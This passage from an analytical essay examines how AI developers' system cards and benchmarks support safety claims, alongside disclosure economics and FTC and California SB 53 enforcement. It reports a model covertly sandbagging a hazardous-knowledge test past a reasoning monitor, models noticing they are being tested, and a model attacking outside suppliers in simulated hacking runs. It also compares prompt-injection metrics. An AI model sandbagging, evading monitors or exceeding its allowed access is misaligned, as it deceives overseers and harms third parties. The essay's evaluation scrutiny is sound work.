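A more complicated scoring rule offers little protection on its own. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) proves that rigging a ranking through benchmark-specific training is NP-hard under two common ways of combining results, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently. But a vendor choosing among 24 scenarios has fewer than 17 million combinations to consider, and a computer could check them all.

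Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard counter private attempts by publishing every score permanently and limiting how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. The leaderboard's milder April 2026 policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions privately, but marks the released version's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes dilute the effect of the luck that helped that version get chosen. A laboratory could remove that effect entirely by retesting the chosen version and reporting only the second result.

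*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that developers publicly register, in advance, examples of results that would signal a substantially higher risk than expected. This would make a bad result harder to explain away, though the proposal lets developers revise their interpretation as they learn more.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose checking whether a model recognizes tests by repeating the same tasks in settings that resemble ordinary use, then removing suspected clues one at a time to see which change the model's behavior. If the developer alone decides what ordinary use looks like, it can choose settings in which its model behaves well, so Vishwarupe and colleagues want independent auditors, or institutions that use the model, to be able to challenge the choice.

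## What frontier model reports claim and leave out

Auditors can challenge a developer's choice of test settings only if they know what the developer chose. For most outsiders, the system card is the only record of those choices. To check a safety claim in a system card, a reader needs the wording of the claim, the tests behind it, and some idea of which results would have led the developer to the opposite conclusion. In 2025, developers usually published test results without explaining what would have changed their conclusions.

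### What the 2025 reports left unexplained

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examines how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their models' capabilities were not too dangerous. The companies reported many high scores but rarely explained why those scores implied safety.

OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three biology tests and did well on a fourth that OpenAI thought was becoming too easy to be useful. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats, but it didn't explain what results would have shown that o3 could already do so. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without any human scores for comparison. Either company may have been right about its model, but outsiders had no way to check.

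Stein-Perlman also criticized the companies' elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Three examples show how much it can matter:

- **AI research.** Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic ran it on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR had previously got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24, so the gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models.
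- **Number of attempts.** Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, and got about 0.72.
- **Cybersecurity.** On one set of tests that Meta had used to rule out dangerous capabilities, other researchers raised the score from 5% to 100%. These appear to be the buffer overflow tests described earlier.

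Stein-Perlman acknowledges cherry-picking these examples, so they show how large the error can be but not how large it usually is. The higher figure also isn't always the right one. Anthropic noted that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's, though Stein-Perlman objects that it didn't explain why. Allowing several attempts makes sense if the user can easily tell which one worked. A hacker can run ten exploits and keep the one that succeeds, but someone following ten different laboratory procedures may not find out for weeks which was correct.

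The claims soon changed. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had begun to say that their strongest models might have dangerous biology capabilities, and to argue that their safeguards prevented misuse. OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published reasonable evidence that their filters were robust, but Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its safeguards.

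### A biology claim in a 2026 system card

Readers can trace one claim in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) most of the way from its wording to the tests. OpenAI concluded that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical" for biological and chemical risk. A model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without a human.

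OpenAI argues that designing a new pathogen is one of several bottlenecks to creating a new biological threat, and that a model that could help with this should be good at predicting how biological changes affect proteins and viruses. Astra missed OpenAI's threshold on all four tests of such predictions, so OpenAI judged it to be below Critical.

| What the model had to predict | Threshold | Best reported score |
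|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a viral shell assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus and its bacterial host's DNA will mutate | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

This answers much of Stein-Perlman's criticism. OpenAI published its thresholds, so a reader can see that a score of 0.65 on the protein test would have been a warning sign. It also explained what the tests were meant to represent and ran three of them on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

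The thresholds are less well supported. OpenAI says they were difficult to set. For the three newest tests, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for one of them. All four tests concern design, but the bottlenecks discussed at an OpenAI workshop for 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders also included creative ideas, practical laboratory help and automation.

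OpenAI argues that the protein test is easier than open-ended design, so a low score suggests limited ability at the harder task. That is reasonable, but some evidence in the card suggests otherwise. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested two versions of Astra for OpenAI, found that they were the first models to produce designable proteins within the limits of its own design task. Producing such proteins falls well short of designing a pathogen, but it is closer to design than any of the four predictions.

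OpenAI's argument for its biology claim also depends on Astra having tried its best. In a separate experiment, OpenAI instructed the model to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor had caught nearly all of those made by Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. The card contains no evidence that Astra did so on the biology tests, but these results weaken the assumption that it tried its best.

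OpenAI's claim about AI self-improvement is harder to check. The company reports that Astra is below the threshold for High, the level beneath Critical. In the main test, Astra fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. OpenAI says this score is below its threshold, but its commentary doesn't give the threshold's value or mention a threshold for any of the other four tests in this domain. A reader can't tell from the commentary how close Astra came to a High rating.

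### When the claim is about safeguards

In cybersecurity, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. The evidence is easier to assess because it consists of attacks that worked. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and did not guide its research. After 29 hours, the model had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

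Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. OpenAI could have cited these results to argue for a lower rating, but it chose the more cautious one.

After that rating, the decision to release Astra depended on a different claim, that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI offers plenty of evidence for this, including that four private red-teaming organizations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. But it did not publish a figure that the safeguards as a whole had to meet. Its leaders based their decision on an internal report, and the card contains only a summary of it. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi observes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta often withhold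 the most important evidence from their release documents.

OpenAI's reason is that some details would help attackers. It withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into because their makers may not have fixed the flaws, and it kept its biological threat scenarios private because they might be hazardous in themselves. These are good reasons to withhold an exploit or a description of what a filter misses, but much weaker reasons to withhold a pass mark, since an attacker would learn little from the number of bugs that Astra would have had to fix to be rated High. As a compromise, OpenAI has shown material that really is dangerous to outsiders, which allows some scrutiny, though only by people OpenAI selects.

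### Claims that depend on another model

OpenAI also claims that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with each model and used an automated monitor to check for serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without permission. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. This supports the claim as worded, but the comparison sets no acceptable level of misbehavior, so it doesn't establish that 34 is low enough.

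Outside testers were more cautious about alignment. OpenAI includes their findings in the card:

- Apollo Research had three days of testing. In 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore did not consider low rates of misbehavior to be substantial evidence either way.
- The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software suppliers in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more clearly, this fell to 2 of 500.

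Astra could therefore be an improvement on Sol and still do things its users would strongly object to. Astra sometimes recognized that the institute's test was a simulation, so its behavior there may also overstate what it would do on a real network.

Some developers avoid repeating tests by comparing a new model with one they have already tested. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) opens its risk assessment by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and has no new concerning alignment properties. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on tests of Gemini 3 Pro, a more capable model that had not reached any of Google's critical capability levels. OpenAI skipped the Critical biology tests for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller relative of Astra, because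 Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the High tests.

Skipping some tests because a new model is not more capable overall than an earlier one is a sensible way to save experts' time, and developers can fairly object to an outside standard that required every test for every small model. But the earlier results apply to the new model only if its safeguards are at least as strong and it is no more capable in the relevant domain. A comparison of overall capability doesn't establish either condition.

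Relying on earlier reports also makes claims harder to check. To check the claim about Gemini 3 Flash, a reader has to find the report on Gemini 3 Pro, and then Google's framework, to learn what Google tested. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash for further limitations and acceptable uses. Each reference may be accurate, but a mistake in an early report can carry over into all the later ones.

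### Which risks the reports cover

The table compares the severe-risk domains in OpenAI's card for Astra with those in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

| Domain | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Google, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Rated High | No critical level reached |
| Chemical | Rated High, based mainly on biology tests | No critical level reached |
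| Radiological and nuclear | No category | No critical level reached |
| Cybersecurity | Rated Critical | No critical level reached |
| AI research and self-improvement | Rated below High | No critical level reached |
| Harmful manipulation | No category | No critical level reached |
| Misalignment | Tested, but not rated | Exploratory approach |

A test of OpenAI's claims about severe risks would therefore leave out manipulation, one of the four risks that the European code specifies. OpenAI does test Astra for related problems, such as encouraging emotional reliance and misleading users about its work. It may also assess manipulation in unpublished documents. Google's report has the broader list, but it is almost a year older and covers an earlier model. Google has since updated the underlying policy in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

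A single risk category can also cover risks that a developer tested unequally. OpenAI gives biological and chemical risk a single rating. It considers biological threats potentially more severe, so it concentrates on biology tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category. A model with unusual skill in chemistry could be rated too low.

Developers differ just as much in how they test the same domain. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared tests relevant to a model deceiving or evading its overseers. One developer had run five tests of stealth and seven of situational awareness, a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings. Another had published only outside tests by Apollo Research, and others had none.

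### Before and after safeguards

A result also depends on which version of a model the developer tested. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test every model both before and after they apply safeguards. The first test measures how much harm could follow if someone got around the safeguards or stole the model. The second measures whether the safeguards work. Most developers at the time reported only one of these tests.

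Bowen and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI illustrated the argument with four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's dangerous knowledge from chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

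| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Only GPT-4o combined high knowledge with frequent compliance. If we consider only knowledge, o1 looks as worrying as GPT-4o. It looks as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro on compliance alone, but a thief who removed o1's safeguards would have a more knowledgeable model. Bowen and colleagues chose arbitrary cut-offs for their example and did not present it as a formal safety evaluation. The compliance rate also doesn't measure how much help an attacker would get, because a model that complies may give a useless answer.

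Astra's biology results show how safeguards can hide a capability. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% of the 60 questions correctly, below the expert baseline of 80% that OpenAI uses as its threshold for High. But Astra refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure probably lies in between, since Astra would have got some of those questions wrong. A developer that reported only the raw score could have truthfully claimed that its model scored below the threshold.

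The card reports that OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the filters used in the finished product. SecureBio tested a version with safeguards, which refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 66.2% and answered 99%, so the version SecureBio tested gave better protection but also refused more harmless requests.

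Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as separate products, but its *System Card* (2026) describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and has additional protections in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A claim that "the model" refuses dangerous biology requests might therefore be true only of Fable.

Outside testers who put hazardous questions to the current version could also mistake another model's answers for Fable 5.2's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page explains that the product automatically sends many biology and cybersecurity queries to less capable models if its safeguards flag them. The results would be a fair test of what the public can get from the product, but they could badly understate what Fable 5.2 can do.

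### Labels that delay a report

What a developer calls a release can affect whether and when it publishes any of this evidence. As of April 9, 2025, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, according to Fortune (2025). At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the company had promised to publish its models' capabilities and limitations and to be transparent about its risk assessments. A spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

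Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated a week later. In it, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report only once the 2.5 series became "generally available", and would report on dangerous capabilities on a separate schedule. The public could therefore use the model while Google still called it a preview, before the fuller account of its safety was published.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a footnote explains that Google released it "as an experimental model only". More recently, Google published some evidence sooner for Gemini 3 Pro, whose model card and framework report both date from November 2025.

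Developers have some reason to treat early releases differently, since they may still be changing the model and a report on a version that disappears in a month has limited value. This argument is good when only a few invited testers have access, but much weaker when anyone can sign up, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use an experimental model too. A reporting rule based on who can use a model would be harder to avoid than one based on whether the developer calls it experimental.

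### Four companies, four ways to measure prompt injection

Even when developers publish results in the same domain, readers may be unable to compare them. On June 1, 2026, VentureBeat published a comparison of prompt-injection results from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. No two companies had used the same metrics, according to *Study Finds Four Major AI Labs Use Incompatible Prompt Injection Metrics* (2026). Anthropic reported that attackers took over an agent controlling a web browser in 31% of scenarios before safeguards intervened. The others tested different situations, such as hostile instructions in a document the model had to summarize, and defined success differently.

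A buyer who ranked the four companies by their headline figures might therefore choose the one with the easiest test. VentureBeat advised security teams to consider each company's results on their own terms and ask for details of the method. The companies can reasonably reply that their products differ. A browser agent reads pages written by strangers, while a model that summarizes a company's own files faces fewer attackers, and a single test might suit neither. These differences justify a common test for each type of product, but not a separate test for each of four companies with similar agents.

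OpenAI's results for Astra show how much the choice of measure matters, even for one model. In OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, an outside company, used a different set of attacks and found an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, down from 27.0%.

Part of the gap comes from the number of attempts. If each attack had a 0.21% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed about 3% of the time. The rest must come from other differences, such as harder attacks. The improvement was also larger in OpenAI's test, where failures fell to about one eighteenth of their previous rate, than in Gray Swan's, where they fell to about a third. This may be because OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and also used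 GPT-Red for the internal test. The two measures differ too much to be sure, but a buyer facing attackers who don't use GPT-Red should give more weight to Gray Swan's result.

### Applying one set of criteria to every developer

Outsiders can avoid some of these problems by writing the criteria themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, scores the frameworks behind the system cards on 65 criteria that its researchers adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a quotation, the reasoning behind the score and a suggested improvement.

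Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |
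| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The overall 54% is the average of the four scores above it, which suggests that the four parts are weighted equally. A reader who cares mostly about how companies analyze risks could reasonably give that part more weight and would get a lower ceiling.

The ratings show omissions that a test based only on developers' claims would miss. Most companies scored close to zero for committing to look for previously unknown risks, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. The researchers also found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to determine whether a company has kept a commitment.

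However, the researchers rated written commitments, which they caution may not match what a company does, so a low score doesn't measure danger. A careful company that writes little would score badly, and a careless one could raise its score by copying its competitors' best paragraphs. The criteria also reflect the researchers' own views, since they come from a proposed framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped to write. Companies might object that rules for reactors don't suit a technology whose risks are still poorly understood. The 54% figure weakens that objection, because at least one AI company had already adopted each of the practices behind it.

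*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) applies common criteria to individual test results instead of company policies. The researchers reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice to decide what a report should contain, then built a public tool that collects results from many sources into records with the same structure. Each record traces a score to the exact benchmark, subset and scoring rule behind it. The tool flags missing details needed to repeat the test, gaps in the documentation, and differences in set-up that make scores hard to compare. It also flags whether the developer or an outsider reported the score.

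They applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the settings used to generate answers. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported on a test, the developers had provided none of these details and the outsiders had provided 16.6%. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several organizations reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases.

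Evaluation Cards standardize how evaluations are reported but not which tests evaluators run. Reuel and colleagues let evaluators leave fields empty because earlier documentation schemes failed partly by requiring too much work. This makes the format easier to adopt, but the cards can't include results for tests that nobody ran. If OpenAI had no test of harmful manipulation, a reader would learn nothing about that risk from even a complete set of cards for Astra.

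The format would be more useful for checking developers' objections to comparison. OpenAI rightly warns readers not to compare Astra's safety scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and test data change over time. For one cybersecurity benchmark, changes to the scoring rule and the software that runs the test raised scores slightly. If every score came with a record of its scoring rule and settings, readers could see which comparisons were still valid.

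## How tests and penalties tied to claims affect disclosure

Developers can leave fields blank even in a common record format such as Evaluation Cards. Whether they do depends partly on what readers infer from a blank, a question economists have studied since the early 1980s.

### Why a seller might reveal everything

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as it likes but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that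 a box with no label is empty. A seller who expects this will print the exact number.

Paul Milgrom reached a similar conclusion in the same year. In the version of his argument in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018), the firm with the best news discloses it. Buyers then know that no silent firm has the best news, so the firm with the second-best news has a reason to disclose too, and so on, in a process economists call unravelling.

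Suppose many developers sell guardrails whose quality in one domain, such as data leakage, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Buyers know the spread and pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

1. If nobody discloses, buyers expect 0.5 from everyone. Any developer above 0.5 would get a better price by disclosing.
2. Once those developers disclose, the silent ones lie between 0 and 0.5, and buyers expect 0.25 from them. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 now do better by disclosing.
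3. The price of silence falls to 0.125, and more developers disclose.

Each round halves the price a silent developer can get. After ten rounds that price is below 0.001, and in the end only a developer with a quality of 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing its quality.

### When disclosure is costly, or there is nothing to disclose

Testing a product and publishing the results costs money, and Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, examined how much sellers disclose in a market. To see what a cost does to the example, call it *c*, and call *T* the quality at which a developer is indifferent between disclosing and keeping quiet. Everyone below *T* keeps quiet, so buyers expect *T*/2 from a silent developer. A developer at *T* that discloses gets a price of *T* and pays *c*. The two options are equally good when:

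*T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*

Only developers with a quality above 2*c* disclose. If *c* is 0.1, a developer with a quality of 0.3 gets 0.2 by disclosing and 0.1 by staying silent, so it discloses. A developer at 0.15 would get only 0.05 by disclosing, so it stays silent. If *c* reaches 0.5, even the best developer gains nothing by disclosing, so none do.

Jovanovic did not think this justified mandatory disclosure. He concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is good for society. The example suggests a reason. When *c* is 0.1, 80% of developers disclose and the industry spends 0.08 per product, but average quality is still 0.5, so the spending only moves revenue from worse developers to better ones. Jovanovic warned that his results seemed to depend on special features of his model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality. The example also includes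 only buyers and sellers. Patients benefit if a published leakage score keeps a bad filter away from their medical records, but the filter's price does not reflect their losses.

A developer may also keep quiet because it has never run the test. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out a 1985 model by Ronald Dye in which a share *p* of sellers do not know their own quality and cannot prove that they don't. In the guardrail example, buyers who see silence are looking at two groups: untested products, which average 0.5, and tested products below the threshold *T*, which average *T*/2. The threshold is the quality that equals the average of both groups:

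*T* = [*p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*T*²/2] ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)*T*], which gives *T* = √*p* ÷ (1 + √*p*)

If one developer in four has never tested for leakage, buyers will expect a score of one third from any developer that doesn't disclose a result. A developer that tested and scored below one third can therefore withhold its result and pass for one that hasn't tested. Even if only 4% of developers are untested, the bottom sixth of the tested ones can do this.

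Smith suggests that a firm that obviously has information is more likely to stay silent because disclosing it would do harm, and that Dye's model fits better when outsiders can't tell whether the firm has it. A frontier developer with a biology team almost certainly knows its model's biology scores, so if it withholds them, it probably fears helping attackers or competitors, or looking bad. A small guardrail vendor may never have checked for leaks between users' sessions.

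### An unclaimed domain as an unlabeled box

If unravelling worked perfectly, claim-relative evaluation would leave few gaps. Buyers would treat an unclaimed domain like Grossman's unlabeled box and assume that the product had no protection there. Any vendor with some protection would then claim it, and the laboratory would test it. This requires several things to be true of the market:

- **Buyers notice the omission.** Anyone can see how big a box of apples is, but a vendor's documentation doesn't show how many domains it could have covered.
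- **Buyers know that the vendor has tested the domain.** Otherwise silence may mean ignorance.
- **The vendor can prove its quality cheaply.** Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. "Protection against prompt injection" is closer to the boast.
- **Lying doesn't pay.** According to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, unravelling depends on antifraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful.
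- **Buyers agree on what is better.** A guardrail that blocks anything resembling an attack may suit a school and annoy a security company, so its vendor may prefer not to advertise how strict it is.
- **Disclosure doesn't start a price war.** *Strategic information disclosure* (2011) shows that firms whose products have several attributes may keep quiet even when disclosure is free. Better-informed buyers can become more sensitive to price, which makes the firms compete harder and earn less.
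- **Buyers draw the pessimistic conclusion.**

A laboratory can aid disclosure by listing domains, which shows buyers what a vendor could have claimed, and by running tests that let the vendor prove a score. But averaging scores over only the claimed domains can undo this help. In Grossman's model, buyers assume the worst about anything a seller doesn't disclose. The average instead gives a vendor the same score it would get if its product did equally well in the domains it left out.

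If the vendor of the hypothetical Product A disclosed its weak output protection, A's average over claimed domains would fall from 90 to 46.7. If the laboratory counted unclaimed domains as zero, the same disclosure would raise A's score from 30 to 40.8. The laboratory would be treating silence as a sign of weakness, as a sceptical buyer would, so the vendor would gain by disclosing.

### Do people read silence as bad news?

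Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the last assumption in a laboratory. In each round of their game, a sender learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver or leave the message blank. The sender could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should reveal the number, and a receiver who sees a blank should guess 1.

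Disclosure in the game was incomplete, with senders showing favorable numbers and withholding unfavorable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when a number was withheld, and guessed too high. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld, so withholding was more than a careless mistake.

Senders can gain by withholding information even when receivers are only slightly too trusting. Suppose senders withhold every 1 and 2 and show everything else, so that the withheld numbers average 1.5. If receivers guess 2, they are too high by only half a point on average, but a sender with a 1 gains a whole point by withholding it, and a sender with a 2 has no reason to show it.

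Receivers were not sceptical enough of blank messages when they did not get repeated feedback. A guardrail buyer gets much worse feedback than a player in a game. The buyer may learn of a leak months later, or never, and may not connect it with a missing line in the documentation. The players also had an easier task, since they could see that a message was blank and knew that the sender had the number. A bank's security team, however, has more experience and more at stake than most people in an experiment. The study therefore doesn't show how many guardrail buyers would be fooled, but it is a good reason for a laboratory to print "not claimed, not tested" beside a score instead of leaving readers to infer it.

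### How the FTC polices claims

Unravelling also depends on sellers telling the truth. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. It used this power against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, over a claim about the tool's performance.

Workado advertised its detector as more than 98% accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the underlying model correctly classified nonacademic AI-generated text only about 53% of the time. The complaint alleged that the model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify academic text, while Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy. According to the FTC, Workado had told customers that many kinds of writing went into building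 the detector, from Wikipedia entries to blog posts.

The FTC alleged that the 98% claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked evidence for it at the time. Because of that last ground, a company that advertises a guess can break the law even if the number turns out to be right, so it has to test first.

Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order 3-0. The company may advertise how well its detection products work only if the statement is not misleading and Workado has competent and reliable evidence for it at the time. It must keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC on its compliance. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. Each violation of a final order can bring a penalty of up to $53,088.

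These terms don't require Workado to make the detector more accurate. It could comply by improving the product, finding evidence for a lower accuracy figure, or deleting the figure. The claim might have been true if Workado had advertised the detector only for academic text. The FTC protected customers from a false statement, as a claim-relative evaluation would, but left them to decide whether to buy a detector that might have no advertised accuracy figure.

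The FTC can treat an omission as deceptive if it makes what the company did say misleading, but complete silence is harder to treat as deceptive. In a 1984 case about tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers, the FTC found International Harvester's failure to warn its customers properly unfair but not deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. This test doesn't require a false claim, so it is closer to a fixed standard than the deception test is.

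### The 2026 inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is now examining frontier developers, CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On October 14, 2026, the agency sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Investigators could use these to compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew.

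On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said in Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

These demands are a way to gather evidence before possible litigation, and they do not show that either company deceived anyone. It is not yet clear whether the FTC will focus on deception or unfairness. If it pursues deception, developers will have a reason to check their safety statements carefully, and perhaps to make fewer of them. An unfairness case would give them a reason to prevent the incidents, regardless of what they had said about safety.

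On the day of the FTC's subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

### California makes developers keep their own promises

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies the same idea to safety frameworks. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. California (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

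When a large developer releases a new frontier model, California law requires it to publish the results of the risk assessments it made under its framework and say whether outside evaluators took part, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The developer must also send a state agency summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in these disclosures, but does not require it.

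The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold. The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances (DLA Piper, 2025).

Legislators added that exemption while discussing the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The final maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Bad publicity or losing a customer could easily cost a company more.

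The law punishes developers for failing to do what they promised, so they can comply either by doing more or by promising less. A developer that promises to run ten tests breaks the law if it skips one. If it promises only to run "appropriate" tests, it can skip nine of them and argue that the tenth was enough.

### An alleged violation and an ambiguous sentence

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said OpenAI's own framework required a model with this rating to have special safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

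OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report. According to Fortune, that report says the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work independently for a long time.

OpenAI's reading may well be what its staff meant, since a model that can find software flaws but cannot pursue a goal for long is less likely to undermine its own developer. But this reading makes the promise harder to check. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets High and Critical thresholds for cybersecurity but not for long-range autonomy, which it lists as a research category. Outsiders can therefore check whether OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity, but they have no published threshold for judging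 its autonomy.

The case also supports the law. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published a framework, and OpenAI had to explain in public what a sentence in it meant. If OpenAI had published no framework, or one full of phrases such as "where appropriate", the Midas Project would have had much less basis for a complaint. The law therefore helps hold companies to definite promises, but it also gives them a reason to avoid making them.

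### Why an honest developer might claim less

Penalties can lead even an honest vendor to claim less than its system achieves. Suppose a guardrail blocks 90% of attacks, and a regulator will test it on 300 randomly chosen attacks and fine the vendor if the result is below the advertised rate. A vendor that advertises 90% has almost an even chance of being fined by bad luck. To reduce that chance to 5%, it must advertise about 87%.

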